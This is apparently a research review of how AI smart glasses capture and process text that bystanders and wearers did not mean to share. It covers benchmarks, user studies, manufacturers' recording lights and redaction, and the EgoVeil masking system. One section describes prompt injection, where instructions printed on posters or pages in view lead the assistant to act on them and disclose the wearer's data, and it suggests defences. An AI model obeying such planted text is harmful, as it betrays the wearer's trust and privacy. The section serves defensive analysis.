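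To look up an object, SuperLens can also crop it out of the photo and send that part to an image search engine. If the object is a letter or a card, another company then receives a picture of it, which the wearer may not expect. *JOVE ICE* (2026), which describes a newer system for AI glasses, also uses SUPERGLASSES for testing, along with WearVQA, a set of 2,500 questions about first-person pictures.

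For privacy, the biggest gap in these benchmarks is text the wearer did not ask about. They score a model's answer but do not record what else it read. They also leave out most of the sensitive text a bystander would worry about. Jiang and colleagues used software to hide faces, licence plates and other sensitive information in their photos before anyone wrote questions, and Tang and Shin told participants not to film post, addresses or prescription bottles. These were responsible choices, since both groups planned to share their data. EgoTextVQA, by contrast, rewards a model for reading out sensitive text in at least one sample question, which asks for the licence plate of the car in front.

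A model also has to identify which text the wearer means. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (2026) tests whether models can tell what a person is pointing at in a first-person picture, and some of its questions involve reading. An assistant needs this skill to read a notice the wearer points at and ignore a nearby laptop, but the skill alone does not keep the laptop's text out of a stored transcript.

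In a direct test, researchers would place invented medical letters and bank cards around a room, ask the assistant about something else, and then check what it had transcribed or stored and what it could still recall. Using invented documents would avoid the ethical problem that led the other researchers to leave out real ones.

### What models infer about the wearer

First-person video also reveals a good deal about the person wearing the camera. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could extract this information from 5,625 clips of activities filmed in 131 places and 4,000 clips that people had recorded at home. Three of the seven tasks were to infer the wearer's gender, race and age group. Two were to find other videos of the same wearer, filmed either by the wearer or by someone else. The last two were to match a clip to the place or exact moment of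 its recording.

Li and colleagues report that models inferred attributes such as identity, place, gender and race with 70% to 80% accuracy. A general model with no special training could often infer gender and race, partly from the wearer's hands. With further training, models could also infer identity and place. They inferred personal attributes more accurately when they could first find footage of the wearer from another camera and use it as well.

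Random guessing would score 50% on the gender task, which had two options, and about 33% on the race task, which had three. Crowd workers chose the labels from footage that showed the wearers, so the models were partly predicting how strangers would classify someone. Finding the right person among hundreds is harder, and success at it is more worrying.

None of the seven tasks isolates written text, so EgoPrivacy cannot show how much a stray envelope or an open calendar adds to the risk. It could add a lot, since an envelope with the wearer's name and address gives their identity and location without any analysis of hands or furniture. A pharmacy label, a school newsletter and a payslip, seen on different days, could together reveal a wearer's health, family and income. Similar documents could reveal the same things about a colleague who sits opposite the wearer every day. These risks are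 inferred from what the documents contain, and their size depends on how often assistants capture the text legibly and whether anyone links the records.

### Text that acts as an instruction

Text in view can also expose the wearer to risk by influencing what the assistant does. A vision-language model processes the picture and the question together, so it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the wearer's request from words in the picture. If a poster or page contains instructions for an AI assistant, the model may follow them as though the wearer had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

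The harm that text in the surroundings can do depends on what the assistant has access to. If the assistant can only describe the scene, the worst result is a wrong or misleading answer. If it can also read the wearer's messages, search a stored memory or contact other people, the text could lead it to disclose the wearer's data. Makers are adding such abilities, and Meta's glasses can already call or message a phone number in view. Continuous sensing increases the risk because the assistant may process text that the wearer never noticed or asked about.

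The benchmarks above do not measure this risk, and a model that reads better is not necessarily safer, because it picks up more text that it might mistake for a command. Developers can reduce the danger by training models to treat words in pictures only as information, by limiting the personal data available while the assistant answers a question about the scene, and by having the assistant ask the wearer to confirm before it sends anything. Confirmation works best when the wearer can see what prompted the request. A blind wearer who relies on the assistant to read may have no independent way to check.

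## Studies of wearers, bystanders and blind users

Researchers have used surveys and interviews to ask wearers, bystanders and blind people what they expect and will put up with from a model that can read a neighbour's letter, which laboratory tests can't show. In a few cases, they have also followed people in daily life. Most of these studies concern cameras in general or faces in particular, so their findings often need some adjustment before they apply to text.

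### What wearers offer and what bystanders want

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study and the largest recent comparison, surveyed 232 wearers and 293 bystanders. Only 23% of the "wearers" were current or former users of camera glasses, because the group included people who might buy them. Everyone read six short scenes in which someone films with the glasses: on a street with travel companions, in a meeting with colleagues, at a party with friends, and among strangers in a mall, a hospital and a gym. They then answered on a 7-point scale from the viewpoint of their own group.

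Wearers rated filming as more reasonable than not in every scene, from 5.92 on the street to 4.17 in the gym. Bystanders were more worried about privacy than wearers, with an average rating of 5.07 compared with 4.59. The difference was statistically significant in four scenes but not in the hospital or the meeting room, where a camera is most likely to capture a patient's file or a confidential slide. Bystanders' concern was high in the hospital (5.26), so the most likely explanation for the lack of a significant difference there is that wearers were worried too. In the meeting room, bystanders may have felt less free to object. About 35% said they would accept being filmed at work, compared with 10% to 15% elsewhere.

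Wang and colleagues also compared what bystanders wanted to know and control with what wearers would offer. Across all the scenes, the only significant differences were that bystanders wanted more say over sharing and wanted wearers to ask for consent before recording. The gap on sharing was widest in the gym, at just over one point. The groups did not differ significantly overall on how long a wearer keeps recordings or what AI does with them, the questions closest to the reading and storing of text. The only filter in the questionnaire blurred faces, so the study did not measure how much bystanders would value one that hid papers and screens.

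Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses were less concerned about privacy, while bystanders were worried regardless of how much they knew about them. People with few worries are also more likely to take an interest in the glasses, so the finding about wearers doesn't show that using them makes people worry less.

In a second study, ten pairs rated twelve protections. Each pair consisted of a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer. Geofencing, which turns the camera off in sensitive places, got the highest privacy scores, with 6.8 out of 7 from the researchers and 6.0 from the wearers. An app through which bystanders could grant or refuse permission also scored well for privacy, but wearers gave it 2.6 for convenience. One said that at a tourist site he might have to negotiate with 100 people. Another dismissed warnings: "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop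 it?"

None of the twelve protections specifically hides text. Geofencing would protect a document while it kept the camera off, but GPS cannot distinguish between floors of a building, and a train carriage full of open laptops is unlikely to count as a sensitive place.

Wang and colleagues propose, but have not built, glasses that adapt to their surroundings. In public, the glasses would show a clearer light and blur faces in crowds. In offices, they would announce recording aloud and pick up preferences broadcast by colleagues' phones. In changing rooms, the camera would shut off. In the office example, an employee photographs a whiteboard, and colleagues' preset preferences allow it without further discussion. This respects the people in the room, but a whiteboard can also show a client's name or a job candidate's salary, and neither of those people has set any preferences.

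Earlier research covered text even less. For *Speculative Privacy Concerns About AR Glasses Data Collection*, Gallardo, Choy and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 augmented reality users, recruited partly through forums for games such as Pokémon GO. They asked about 15 kinds of data that future glasses might collect, including brain waves, voiceprints and reaction times. Text was not listed separately, though it would appear in the "video or image" category, and none of the five uses they discussed involved reading.

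The study had 21 participants, so it cannot show how common an opinion is, but it shows why people are uncomfortable. Participants cared about who would receive the data, such as employers or advertisers, and wanted companies to collect only what they needed. Both concerns apply at least as strongly to text, because an employer can read a payslip directly but would need special analysis to learn anything from brain waves.

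In the Chinese survey, 65% to 90% of bystanders, depending on the scene, said they would act to defend themselves. The scenes were imagined, and people often overestimate how readily they would confront a stranger or leave. Fewer studies observe people directly, though the EgoVeil project on hiding sensitive text includes observations of ten wearers. The best available evidence on bystanders' behaviour comes from a much older problem.

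### Shoulder surfing as a human baseline

Shoulder surfing means reading another person's screen uninvited. *What you think is private is no longer* (Farzand, Macdonald and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 91 UK smartphone users who had noticed someone doing it to them. About half said the person was a stranger, and others mentioned partners, colleagues and children. One participant caught a young child reading a work email.

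About 58% agreed that the experience had affected how they thought about privacy, and 62% wanted extra protection, yet about two thirds went on using their phones in the place where it had happened. Their written explanations make this seem less inconsistent. Many could not avoid the bus or the office, so they kept using their phones there but stopped opening sensitive apps. A study that recorded only where people used their phones would not have detected this change.

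The result also helps interpret the Chinese survey, in which between 52% and 80% of bystanders said they would avoid the camera. On a crowded train, though, many would probably stay in their seats and close the laptop, and they would do even that only if they noticed the glasses. Farzand and colleagues could study only people who had noticed an observer, and they relied on those people's memories of the incident.

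*A Two-Week In-the-Wild Study of Screen Filters and Camera Sliders* (Tjeldflaat, Romare and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 people, mostly in their early twenties, a film that makes their phone screen look dark from the side and a small sliding cover for the front camera.

After two weeks with the filter, participants covered their screens with their hands less often and worried less about others seeing them. The share who avoided video calls in public fell from 82% to 41%, and the share who avoided dating apps from 55% to 27%. Participants rated their messages and banking details about as sensitive as before, but were more willing to display them.

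That extra confidence could backfire. The researchers measured how protected people felt but did not test what a neighbour could still read. The filter limits the view only from the left and right, starting at about 30 to 45 degrees from the centre, so a person standing directly behind a seated user, or a camera on that person's face, can see the screen. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the change may reflect the filter's novelty or participants' wish to give the researchers a good result.

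The slider covers only the phone's own camera, so it does not protect against smart glasses. It was also unpopular with participants, eleven of whom reported practical problems, such as trouble unlocking the phone with their face. Six worried about how the devices made them look, for example anxious or paranoid.

### When the observer is a camera

At a distance, a person nearby is a bigger privacy threat than the glasses. Someone with normal eyesight can read letters that span about five arcminutes, so they can read 2 mm print from about 1.4 metres. In a 12-megapixel photo taken with the glasses from that distance, each letter would span about 3 pixels, too few for current models to read even when the text is clean.

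A camera records text that a person glancing at it would usually remember only vaguely. Tjeldflaat and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment set on public transport in which all 16 participants looked at a stranger's phone at least once, but only four could recall its unlock pattern. A legible frame preserves everything on the screen, including parts the wearer never looked at. The stored text also remains searchable and may reach a company's reviewers.

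A photograph can also have consequences that a glance would not. Farzand and colleagues mention a senior British civil servant who lost their position after someone photographed their laptop screen.

The usual defences against shoulder surfing hold up unevenly against glasses:

| Defence | Against a person | Against glasses that store text |
|---|---|---|
| Tilting the screen or fitting a filter | Works from the side | Works from the side |
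| Dimming the screen | Makes reading harder | Makes reading harder, but software may brighten the picture |
| Scrolling quickly | Leaves little time to read | Weak, because one sharp frame can hold the whole screen |
| Catching the observer looking | Can stop it | May stop further capture, but earlier frames remain |
| Waiting for a private place | Works | Works |

Shoulder surfing is therefore a fair guide to how people react when they notice someone reading their screen, but a poor guide to the harm from glasses, because much of that harm can come later and the screen's owner may not have noticed the reading. Some of the British participants also worried about other people whose data onlookers had seen on the participants' phones, but the survey did not include those people.

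### What blind and low-vision wearers gain

Someone who cannot see a printed letter needs software or another person to read it. Sighted people easily overlook that having a person read it also means giving up some privacy.

Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, interviewed 21 blind and low-vision Americans who used generative AI, mostly through apps rather than glasses. Some had used it to interpret pregnancy tests and mammograms, despite its limited accuracy, because they wanted to keep the results to themselves. One disliked handing a phone to a stranger to get directions, in case the stranger tapped on something else. For these users, AI reduces what family and strangers learn but increases what a company may receive. Comparing an assistant only with not being photographed overlooks the privacy they gain by not having to ask another person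 for help.

McDonnall, Boydstun and Steverson (2026), in *Use of Wearable Devices and Generative AI in the Workplace*, analysed a late-2024 survey of 254 workers with visual impairments in the United States and Canada. Among the 24 who used smart glasses at work, reading was the main use, reported by 20, while 11 used them to identify or describe objects and six to navigate. Sixteen had Meta's glasses. Half of the 24 used their glasses several times a day or all day at work. Fourteen rated them at least "important" for functioning at work, and 19 rated them that highly for life outside work.

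In the same survey, five of the 24 users in 2024 said the glasses were not at all important to their work. Of 12 people who had used wearable devices at work in 2021 and answered both surveys, only four still used them at work in 2024. The researchers did not ask why the others had stopped. The respondents were volunteers, and most were totally blind, so the percentages may not hold for everyone with a visual impairment.

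Small practical tests also show benefits. William Seiple and colleagues assessed 25 people with vision loss on 14 everyday tasks, using two kinds of smart glasses and two phone apps, according to Healio's *AI tools demonstrate effectiveness at helping people with vision loss complete tasks* (2025). Lighthouse Guild, where Seiple is chief research officer, reports that performance improved significantly on many of the tasks. *WhatsAI* (2025), which describes a tool that adapts Ray-Ban Meta glasses for blind users, adds that the gains were largest in tasks involving text. That tool can read medicine labels, cooking instructions and handwritten birthday cards.

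Gao and colleagues report another trial, in which four blind people each completed three paper forms using an assistant that reads the text near a fingertip. Like the cropping in Meta's Lumos system, following the finger may keep the assistant from reading other papers on the desk.

The evidence for the best-selling glasses is thinner. In *Artificial Intelligence Smart Eyeglasses for the Detection and Description of Stationary Objects* (2026), Robert Medina and colleagues tested second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses, mostly on a white tabletop, and the participants were six of the paper's own authors. Reading simple text, such as children's books, was among the things the glasses did best, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI Smart Eyeglasses Show Promise for People with Low Vision*. Reading a bank letter on a cluttered kitchen table would be a harder and more useful test.

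### The limits blind users want

Blind users who want help with reading also care about privacy. Those interviewed by Sharma and colleagues suggested on-device processing, guarantees that companies keep no data, and redaction of sensitive content. One interviewee would not let AI process photos from an expensive restaurant because he feared someone might use them to take away his disability benefits. A smaller model on the glasses may well read less accurately than a large one on a server, and the interviews do not show how much accuracy people would give up for these protections.

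Redaction is particularly difficult for blind users. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (2025) points out that blind people often cannot avoid photographing private objects by accident, and that they sometimes need to ask about a private object. Someone holding a financial statement may want only the customer service number, and software that masks the whole page hides that number along with the account details. If the software masks too little, the user may never find out, since blind people cannot readily check what it has covered. *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people building their own visual aids, therefore treats hiding private content as insufficient on its own. It argues that users can give better-informed consent when they know which AI model a tool uses and can replace it with another.

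The conflict is sharper at work, where a blind employee may need to read documents about clients or patients. Interviewees in the study by Sharma and colleagues felt professionally responsible for keeping such material confidential, and the researchers recommend secure tools that comply with workplace rules. Some employers may not allow such tools. Of the 83 workers in the North American survey who did not use generative AI at work, 31 said they were not allowed to. A ban protects the people in the documents, but the employee may have to go back to asking a colleague to read them aloud.

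### Blind people as bystanders

Blind people can also be bystanders to other people's smart glasses. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 90 people with visual impairments and 96 sighted people about 12 scenes involving phones, smart glasses and security cameras. In each scene, 70% to 90% of the visually impaired respondents said they could seldom or never tell whether a camera was capturing them. A recording light does not help blind people, and they cannot easily tell whether a letter on the table is in view.

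Even so, the visually impaired respondents were more comfortable than the sighted ones in the scenes with smart glasses. Follow-up interviews with 16 of them suggest why. Many associated the glasses with assistive technology, and 12 were more tolerant of cameras when the user had a disability. But five objected even to assistive cameras in very sensitive places, and six opposed round-the-clock use. Several had used such devices and felt they knew when a camera was unnecessary.

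This goodwill may not hold today. Zhao and colleagues surveyed the visually impaired group in early 2021, when smart glasses were rare. The glasses have since become a mass-market product, so most wearers a blind person encounters now are probably sighted.

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which sighted bystanders accepted assistive use more readily, but did not want to share more than a sighted person could naturally see. By that standard, an assistant may read a notice aloud to a blind passenger and perhaps mention what is on the next seat, but keeping a searchable copy of a neighbour's screen would go too far, since a sighted passenger would remember much less.

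People with low vision face an additional problem with their own screens. One interviewee explained that when she magnifies text, people around her can read it more easily. Magnification also helps cameras read the text. Enlarging 2 mm letters to 10 mm gives each letter about 23 pixels instead of 5 in a 12-megapixel photo taken from a metre away, which is enough for current models to read it with little difficulty.

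## Privacy safeguards that manufacturers have built

Manufacturers have designed most of their safeguards to prevent secret filming and the capture of faces. These safeguards do little to protect text, such as a patient's file open on a stranger's laptop, although some of the companies' promises about data would help. Nearly everything known about the safeguards comes from the companies. Google and Samsung developed their glasses together, so their statements largely concern the same hardware. The glasses go on sale on 10 December 2026, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN report from 12 November. Outside researchers have therefore not yet been able to test a shop-bought pair.

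### When the light comes on

On most models of Meta's glasses, the white light on the front doesn't come on every time the camera does, though a bystander who knows about the light would probably assume that it does. According to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (July 2025), the light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video to keep, or streams video. For AI features, Meta leaves the light off and promises other protections, "like removing key identifiable information". If a wearer on a train asks the assistant about a notice, the glasses can therefore photograph a neighbour's laptop without any visible signal.

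The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, launched in 2023, have hardware that turns on a light whenever the camera is in use, so they give bystanders more notice than later models do.

Live AI seems to be another exception. According to Meta's 2026 FAQ for shop staff, the light stays on throughout a live session and goes off when the wearer pauses or ends it. This seems to conflict with the 2025 policy, which Meta justified partly by arguing that people would stop noticing a light that blinked through long AI interactions. Meta may count a live session as streaming, or it may have changed the policy.

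People may well get used to the light, but Meta published no measurements showing that they do. It also doesn't explain why a single question can't trigger the same brief blink as a single photo. Meta also argues that someone who photographs a restaurant may share the picture, while someone who asks for a translation of the menu only wants help. This distinction in intent is reasonable when the picture shows the face of a diner at the next table, but poor when it shows a patient's file, because asking the question immediately sends the picture to Meta.

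Meta's later statements about the light are easy to misread. In July 2026, Meta wrote that the light blinks whenever the glasses capture content "for your gallery". *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions*, published by Biometric Update, singles out that qualification. Meta has also said more broadly that the light always comes on when the camera is capturing. For newer models, that is true only if "capturing" excludes taking pictures to answer a question.

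Google has adopted a similar rule. Juston Payne, who leads product management for its glasses, said on 16 July 2026 that the light should come on when the wearer can review the captured material later, according to eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* (2026). In a statement on 12 November, Google linked the light to photos and videos for the gallery, Pogorelec reports. Asking Gemini, Google's assistant, a question doesn't put a photo in the gallery, so the light apparently stays off.

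Accounts differ on when Samsung's light comes on. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung's smart glasses take privacy seriously*, wrote on 28 July that it comes on whenever the camera is active. Three days later, Android Authority's *Here's how Samsung's smart glasses will keep perverts away (hopefully)* (2026) quoted Samsung executive James Choi, who said that one light facing bystanders and another facing the wearer show "when recording is active". Google's statement is probably the better guide to how the glasses will behave, because it is the most recent and Choi's wording is compatible with it.

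### Whether bystanders notice

Bystanders told Google during its research that a sign of recording would help them most, according to Pogorelec. Meta has tried to make its recording light more visible by widening it from 0.9 mm on the previous model to 2 mm on the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta glasses. In July 2026, Meta said it had tested the light's brightness in daylight and its blinking rate, but it gave no results.

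There appears to be no published field test of how many bystanders notice the light on any of these glasses or know what it means. The closest evidence is a 2025 study of privacy indicators, cited by eWeek, which included a focus group of eight people and a separate evaluation by seven. Participants gave purely visual signals low ratings for bystanders who are distracted or have limited vision, and generally preferred designs that used more than one kind of signal. The study is too small to show how often people miss a light, but a hospital employee working on a laptop can reasonably be considered a distracted bystander.

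Meta's glasses make a shutter sound that only the wearer can hear. The company considers it impractical to make the sound audible at a distance. Privacy experts interviewed by CNN said a light alone isn't enough, and some data protection authorities have similar doubts.

Google is also studying phone alerts that would tell people when smart glasses are nearby. KSL reports Payne's concern that such alerts could flood people's phones and leave them wondering what to do. This objection is serious for bystanders worried about being filmed, who may have to confront a stranger or leave. It is weaker for text, because the hospital employee could close the laptop without speaking to the wearer or identifying them.

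### Tampering and taking the glasses off

Some owners of Meta's glasses have disabled the light that signals recording. Since 2023 the glasses have disabled the camera when they detect that something is covering the light. On 8 July 2026 Meta announced an update that also disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has altered or destroyed the light. Meta said it also removes advertisements, posts and marketplace listings for tampering services, may ban the accounts involved, and takes legal action against people who sell these services. No independent test of the update appears to be public.

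It is also unclear whether covering the light stops the assistant from using the camera. In July, Meta wrote that the glasses could not take photos or videos until the light was clear. In November 2026, the corresponding sentence on Meta's page *Privacy, built in every pair* ruled out only photos and videos "for your gallery", although Meta said on the same page that the glasses would disable the camera. An outside tester could settle this by covering the light and asking the assistant to read a sign.

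Google announced similar tamper detection in November and also relies on rules. Its terms require wearers to get people's permission before recording them, avoid recording in sensitive places and leave the light uncovered. Google can disable the glasses if a wearer breaks the terms. Its app store bans apps that change how the light behaves. Pogorelec describes the tamper detection and face redaction as "design intentions" and advises readers to test them before allowing the glasses into a room where sensitive material is on display.

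Samsung's wear detection, announced in July 2026, stops recording when the wearer takes the glasses off. This could keep glasses left on a desk from accidentally continuing to film the papers around them. The inner light may also remind a wearer who has forgotten that the glasses are recording.

### What the software hides

Google says it designed the glasses to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes a picture. The company's own statement, *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026), also presents indicator lights and encrypted data as protections. Google has not announced any redaction of text. Face redaction applies only when the wearer asks Gemini a question, and every face stays visible in photos and videos that the wearer saves.

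Google may have chosen not to hide text because some uses of the glasses depend on reading it. KSL reports that in CNN's demonstration, a journalist asked Gemini to suggest a non-alcoholic cocktail from a list of ingredients on a table. Gemini could not have read the list if software had hidden all writing.

As of November 2026, licence plates are the only text that Meta's privacy page lists for automatic blurring. They are convenient to start with because they have standard shapes and wearers seldom need help reading them, whereas letters and laptop screens vary in layout. The page doesn't specify whether the blurring happens before the model processes the picture or only before a human reviewer sees it. How accurately such software finds what it should hide is a separate problem.

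### What the companies keep and use

Google's clearest commitments cover what happens to pictures after Gemini answers a question about them. As of 12 November 2026, it promises not to save these pictures in the user's Gemini History or use them to train AI or target ads. It also encrypts data on the glasses and in transit to the phone or cloud.

These promises would reduce the risk to the patient, but they leave gaps. The promise to keep a picture out of the user's history doesn't specify how soon Google deletes its own copy. That promise is also about pictures, so it may not cover words that Gemini has read from a screen and repeated in its answer. Encryption protects the file from someone who intercepts it, but Google's servers still need a readable picture to answer the question. Google has a more secure data-processing system called Private AI Compute, but Pogorelec notes that it isn't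 available on the glasses yet.

Samsung's position is less complete. Choi said in July that the company does not use audio, video or screen-sharing data to train AI. Android Authority asked whether this also applied to still images, which wearers usually send when they ask about a sign or a letter.

Meta confirmed in 2024 that it would use photos from the glasses to train its AI if wearers shared them with Meta AI. According to its 2026 FAQ for shop staff, it does not train on ordinary gallery photos. Since 27 May 2026, Meta has also used people's interactions with Meta AI in the EU to improve the assistant. The FAQ advises staff to acknowledge customers' concerns while "shifting the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED", the two protections least relevant to a picture taken to answer a question.

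Meta keeps recordings of voice requests, including background sound, according to its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (in effect since 22 July 2025). If someone nearby reads out an account number while the wearer is talking to the assistant, the recording may include it. Meta's 90-day limit on keeping accidental recordings starts only when its systems detect the mistake, so an undetected one can be kept for as long as an ordinary recording.

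Wearers can delete recordings and transcripts in the app, though a reviewer may already have heard or read them. Wearers can also choose not to send Meta "Additional Data", but according to Meta's help page as of May 2026, this setting covers information about how people use the device and excludes photos and videos, so turning it off does not protect captured text. Meta also advises wearers to switch the glasses off in places such as a doctor's office or a school, but the person whom the text is about has no comparable control.

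| Feature | Meta | Google | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light for saved photos and video | Yes (July 2026) | Yes (November 2026) | Yes (July 2026) |
| Light for a single question | No, except on the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses (July 2025) | Apparently not (November 2026) | Unclear (July 2026) |
| Response to a covered light | Disables the camera, though wording varies (July and November 2026) | Designed to block photos and video (November 2026) | Stops recording (July 2026) |
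| Recording stops when the glasses come off | No announcement found | No announcement found | Yes (July 2026) |
| Automatic redaction for questions | Faces and licence plates (November 2026) | Faces (November 2026) | No separate announcement found |
| Training on pictures sent with questions | Yes (2024) | No (November 2026) | Not video; still images unclear (July 2026) |
| Human review | Some content shared with Meta AI (2026) | No announcement found | No announcement found |

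### The laptop on the train

None of the announced features would keep the patient's file out of the image when the wearer asks for a translation of the notice. The light would probably stay off, and the employee might not see it anyway. Tamper detection and wear detection wouldn't help, because the wearer hasn't touched the light and has the glasses on. Redaction may hide the employee's face but leaves the patient's name and diagnosis legible.

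Google's limits on history and training could still help the patient afterwards by making it harder for the wearer to return to the picture and by keeping it out of future models. With Meta's glasses, the same picture could reach a contractor. Both companies' protections begin after the glasses have captured the picture, and the patient has to trust them to keep their promises.

Google is also studying location-based limits, though these would rarely cover a train carriage. Payne told CNN that a wearer might get around them by putting the phone in airplane mode, and that location data raises its own privacy concerns.

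Apple does not appear to have published any document about safeguards for smart glasses. ZURB reported in 2026 that the company was considering a camera that could not take photos or video and would supply images only to the AI. The report is second-hand, and Apple may never make such a product. Such a camera would stop wearers from taking secret photos with it, but the AI could still read a nearby laptop screen.

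### Plans for continuous sensing

The *Financial Times* reported on Meta's "super-sensing" prototype two days after the company announced its new tamper measures. Meta executives had reportedly considered leaving the light off while the glasses took photos and recorded sound. According to Biometric Update's account, the wearer could later ask what had happened during the day or where an object was. The system might upload extracted metadata instead of the original photos and audio. Meta has not announced plans to release the prototype.

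The reported plan follows the logic of the 2025 policy, under which AI features do not need the light. If the glasses took a photo every few seconds and blinked each time, people around the wearer would soon ignore the light, as Meta predicted, but without it they would have no warning. Either way, protecting the neighbour's screen would require software that recognised sensitive text and removed it before the glasses stored or sent anything.

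Meta would also have to change its assurances. As of November 2026, it tells customers on its privacy page that the glasses are "active on your command only".

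## Experiments in hiding sensitive text before it is processed

Google's new glasses are designed to redact faces, but not text, before the assistant processes a picture. Researchers have begun testing whether software can hide text too. The software first finds regions that might contain something private, such as a screen, an envelope or a single line of print. It decides which are sensitive and masks them, ideally with a solid block, because a blur can sometimes be partly undone. Then it passes the altered picture to the assistant.

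If a wearer on a train wants a notice translated while a neighbour's laptop shows a patient's file, the software would ideally mask the file and leave the notice readable. It would also have to remove the file from every copy, which in Meta's Lumos design means both the thumbnail and the recognised text.

### Early detectors of places and screens

The first experiments came from lifelogging, in which people wear a camera that takes pictures automatically all day. One system, PlaceAvoider, recognised rooms so that users could block pictures taken in a bathroom or bedroom. Like geofencing, it could not protect papers and screens anywhere else.

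In *ScreenAvoider*, Korayem, Templeman and colleagues (2014) trained a neural network to detect computer screens. They cite a study in which the most common reason lifeloggers gave for withholding a picture was that it showed a monitor. The same people still shared 87% of their pictures that contained monitors, so they evidently thought most screens were harmless.

The network was 99.8% accurate on the researchers' own pictures, but some of those closely resembled the pictures it was trained on. On pictures from 36 other people, it was 91.5% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always answering "no screen". At a setting where four out of five flagged pictures contained a screen, the network found 88% of the screens. The researchers found sensitive content in only eight of the pictures it missed, since about half showed full-screen video games.

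Identifying what was on a screen was much harder. The network could tell email, Facebook and messaging apart from other applications 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to name the application from four options, accuracy fell to 54.2%. Vision-language models have since made this far more practical, because they can describe the text on a screen or page.

### EgoVeil and what wearers want hidden

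For *EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, November 2026), ten people recorded their daily lives with Ray-Ban Meta glasses. They chose what to film and produced about 6.1 hours of video in one-minute clips. Software picked out about 56 distinct frames per clip and divided each frame into about 16 regions. Participants reviewed their own recordings, selected whatever they wanted hidden and explained why, which produced more than 12,000 region annotations.

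Participants judged screens and papers by what they revealed. They accepted a blank screen but not one showing emails or a private conversation. They marked documents because of the names, addresses, billing details or signatures on them, and one participant marked a Wi-Fi router because its label showed the network credentials. They also wanted to hide as little as possible, for example only the label on a pill bottle rather than the whole bottle.

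The participants did not always agree on what to hide. Three wanted shipping labels hidden, while two were happy to leave unopened parcels visible. Some later marked things they had first overlooked. A fixed list of sensitive objects would have suited none of them very well, so Wang and Zhang built a system that learns each wearer's preferences.

The first stage only describes the image. Segmentation software divides the frame into numbered regions, and a vision-language model fills in four fields for each one: what it is, its state, the information it shows and its surroundings. For a parcel, the fields might be "shipping label", "partially readable", "recipient's name and home address" and "near a home entrance". The model does not yet have any information about the wearer's preferences.

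In the second stage, a separate language model receives the description, along with up to three of the wearer's past decisions about similar regions. It gives one score to Mask and another to Keep. The decision depends on the gap between them:

margin = | score(Mask) − score(Keep) |

If the margin is above a set threshold, the software applies the action with the higher score. Otherwise it chooses Ask and shows the region to the wearer, who decides. The wearer's answer goes into a memory of preferences, which the model can use later without retraining. If a new answer conflicts with an old one, the software stops using the old one.

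Running both stages on every video frame would take far too much computation, so the software tracks each region and reuses the masking decision for up to two seconds. If a neighbour opens an email just after a check, the email could stay unmasked for most of that time. At two full-size frames a second, GLIMPSE could capture it three or four times.

### How well EgoVeil worked

Wang and Zhang trained the scoring model on nine participants and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until each person had served as the new user. The software started with an empty memory for each new user and processed their clips in the order they had recorded them.

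On average, EgoVeil masked 84.42% of the regions that participants wanted hidden. Its balanced accuracy, the average of that recall and the share of harmless regions left visible, was 91.93%, which implies that it left about 99.4% of harmless regions visible. But because harmless regions are much more common, only 58.01% of the regions it masked were ones participants wanted hidden.

When the researchers asked the vision-language model directly which regions to hide, it found 7.93% of them. When they split description and decision into separate stages, a language model with no special training found 60.17%, and access to the wearer's past decisions raised this to 73.99%. Training on data from the other nine participants accounted for the rest of the improvement.

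The system depends heavily on its memory of earlier decisions. On the last fifth of each person's clips, recall was 25.10% with an empty memory and 92.22% with all the earlier decisions available. New wearers would therefore get the weakest protection, and they may not yet realise how much the software misses.

The main results also assume that the wearer has confirmed every earlier decision, which nobody would do in practice. Asking about only the 5% of decisions the software is least certain about is more realistic, and it catches more errors than asking at random. The software would have got 39.64% of those decisions wrong, compared with about 16% of decisions picked at random. But if it rechecks 16 regions every two seconds, it makes about 480 decisions a minute, so it would still ask 24 questions a minute. Grouping repeated questions would reduce that number. The researchers simulated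 the answers from existing annotations, so the study doesn't show how long people would tolerate the questions.

Redaction modestly reduced accuracy in later question answering. Wang and Zhang asked two models 150 questions about 50 videos, using both the original and the redacted versions. One model's accuracy fell from 49.33% to 42.67% (ten fewer correct answers), and the other's fell from 55.33% to 52.00% (five fewer). Most of the questions were about objects and events, such as where the wearer had left a phone or how many drinks were on a table, so redaction would probably be more of a problem for a wearer who mainly wants help reading.

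### The risk that remains

A recall of 84.42% means that the software misses 15.58% of sensitive regions. If a scene contains ten of them, it leaves an average of 10 × 0.1558, or about 1.6, unmasked. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one is:

1 − 0.8442¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

So in about four out of five such scenes, something the wearer wanted hidden would still reach the assistant. Reducing that chance to below 10% would require a recall of about 99%.

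However, the errors are probably not independent. If the segmentation software fails to separate a dim or blurred page from the desk, the second stage has nothing to check, and every line on the page may get through. If a wearer starts a new job and brings home a type of document that the memory has never covered, the software could misclassify every document of that type in the same way.

The average is less informative when errors occur together. In the extreme case, the software would mask either all ten regions or none. The average would still be 1.6 misses, and the chance of any miss would fall to 16%, but each failure would expose all ten regions. This could be worse than scattered misses for a patient's file, because exposing the name and the diagnosis together is much more harmful than exposing either alone.

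Video adds risk because the software has to succeed repeatedly. If a letter stays in view for ten seconds and the software decides every two seconds whether to hide it, the chance of at least one miss is 57%, assuming independent errors. Wang and Zhang measured privacy only on annotated frames, so their recall figure does not measure how often full videos expose a region.

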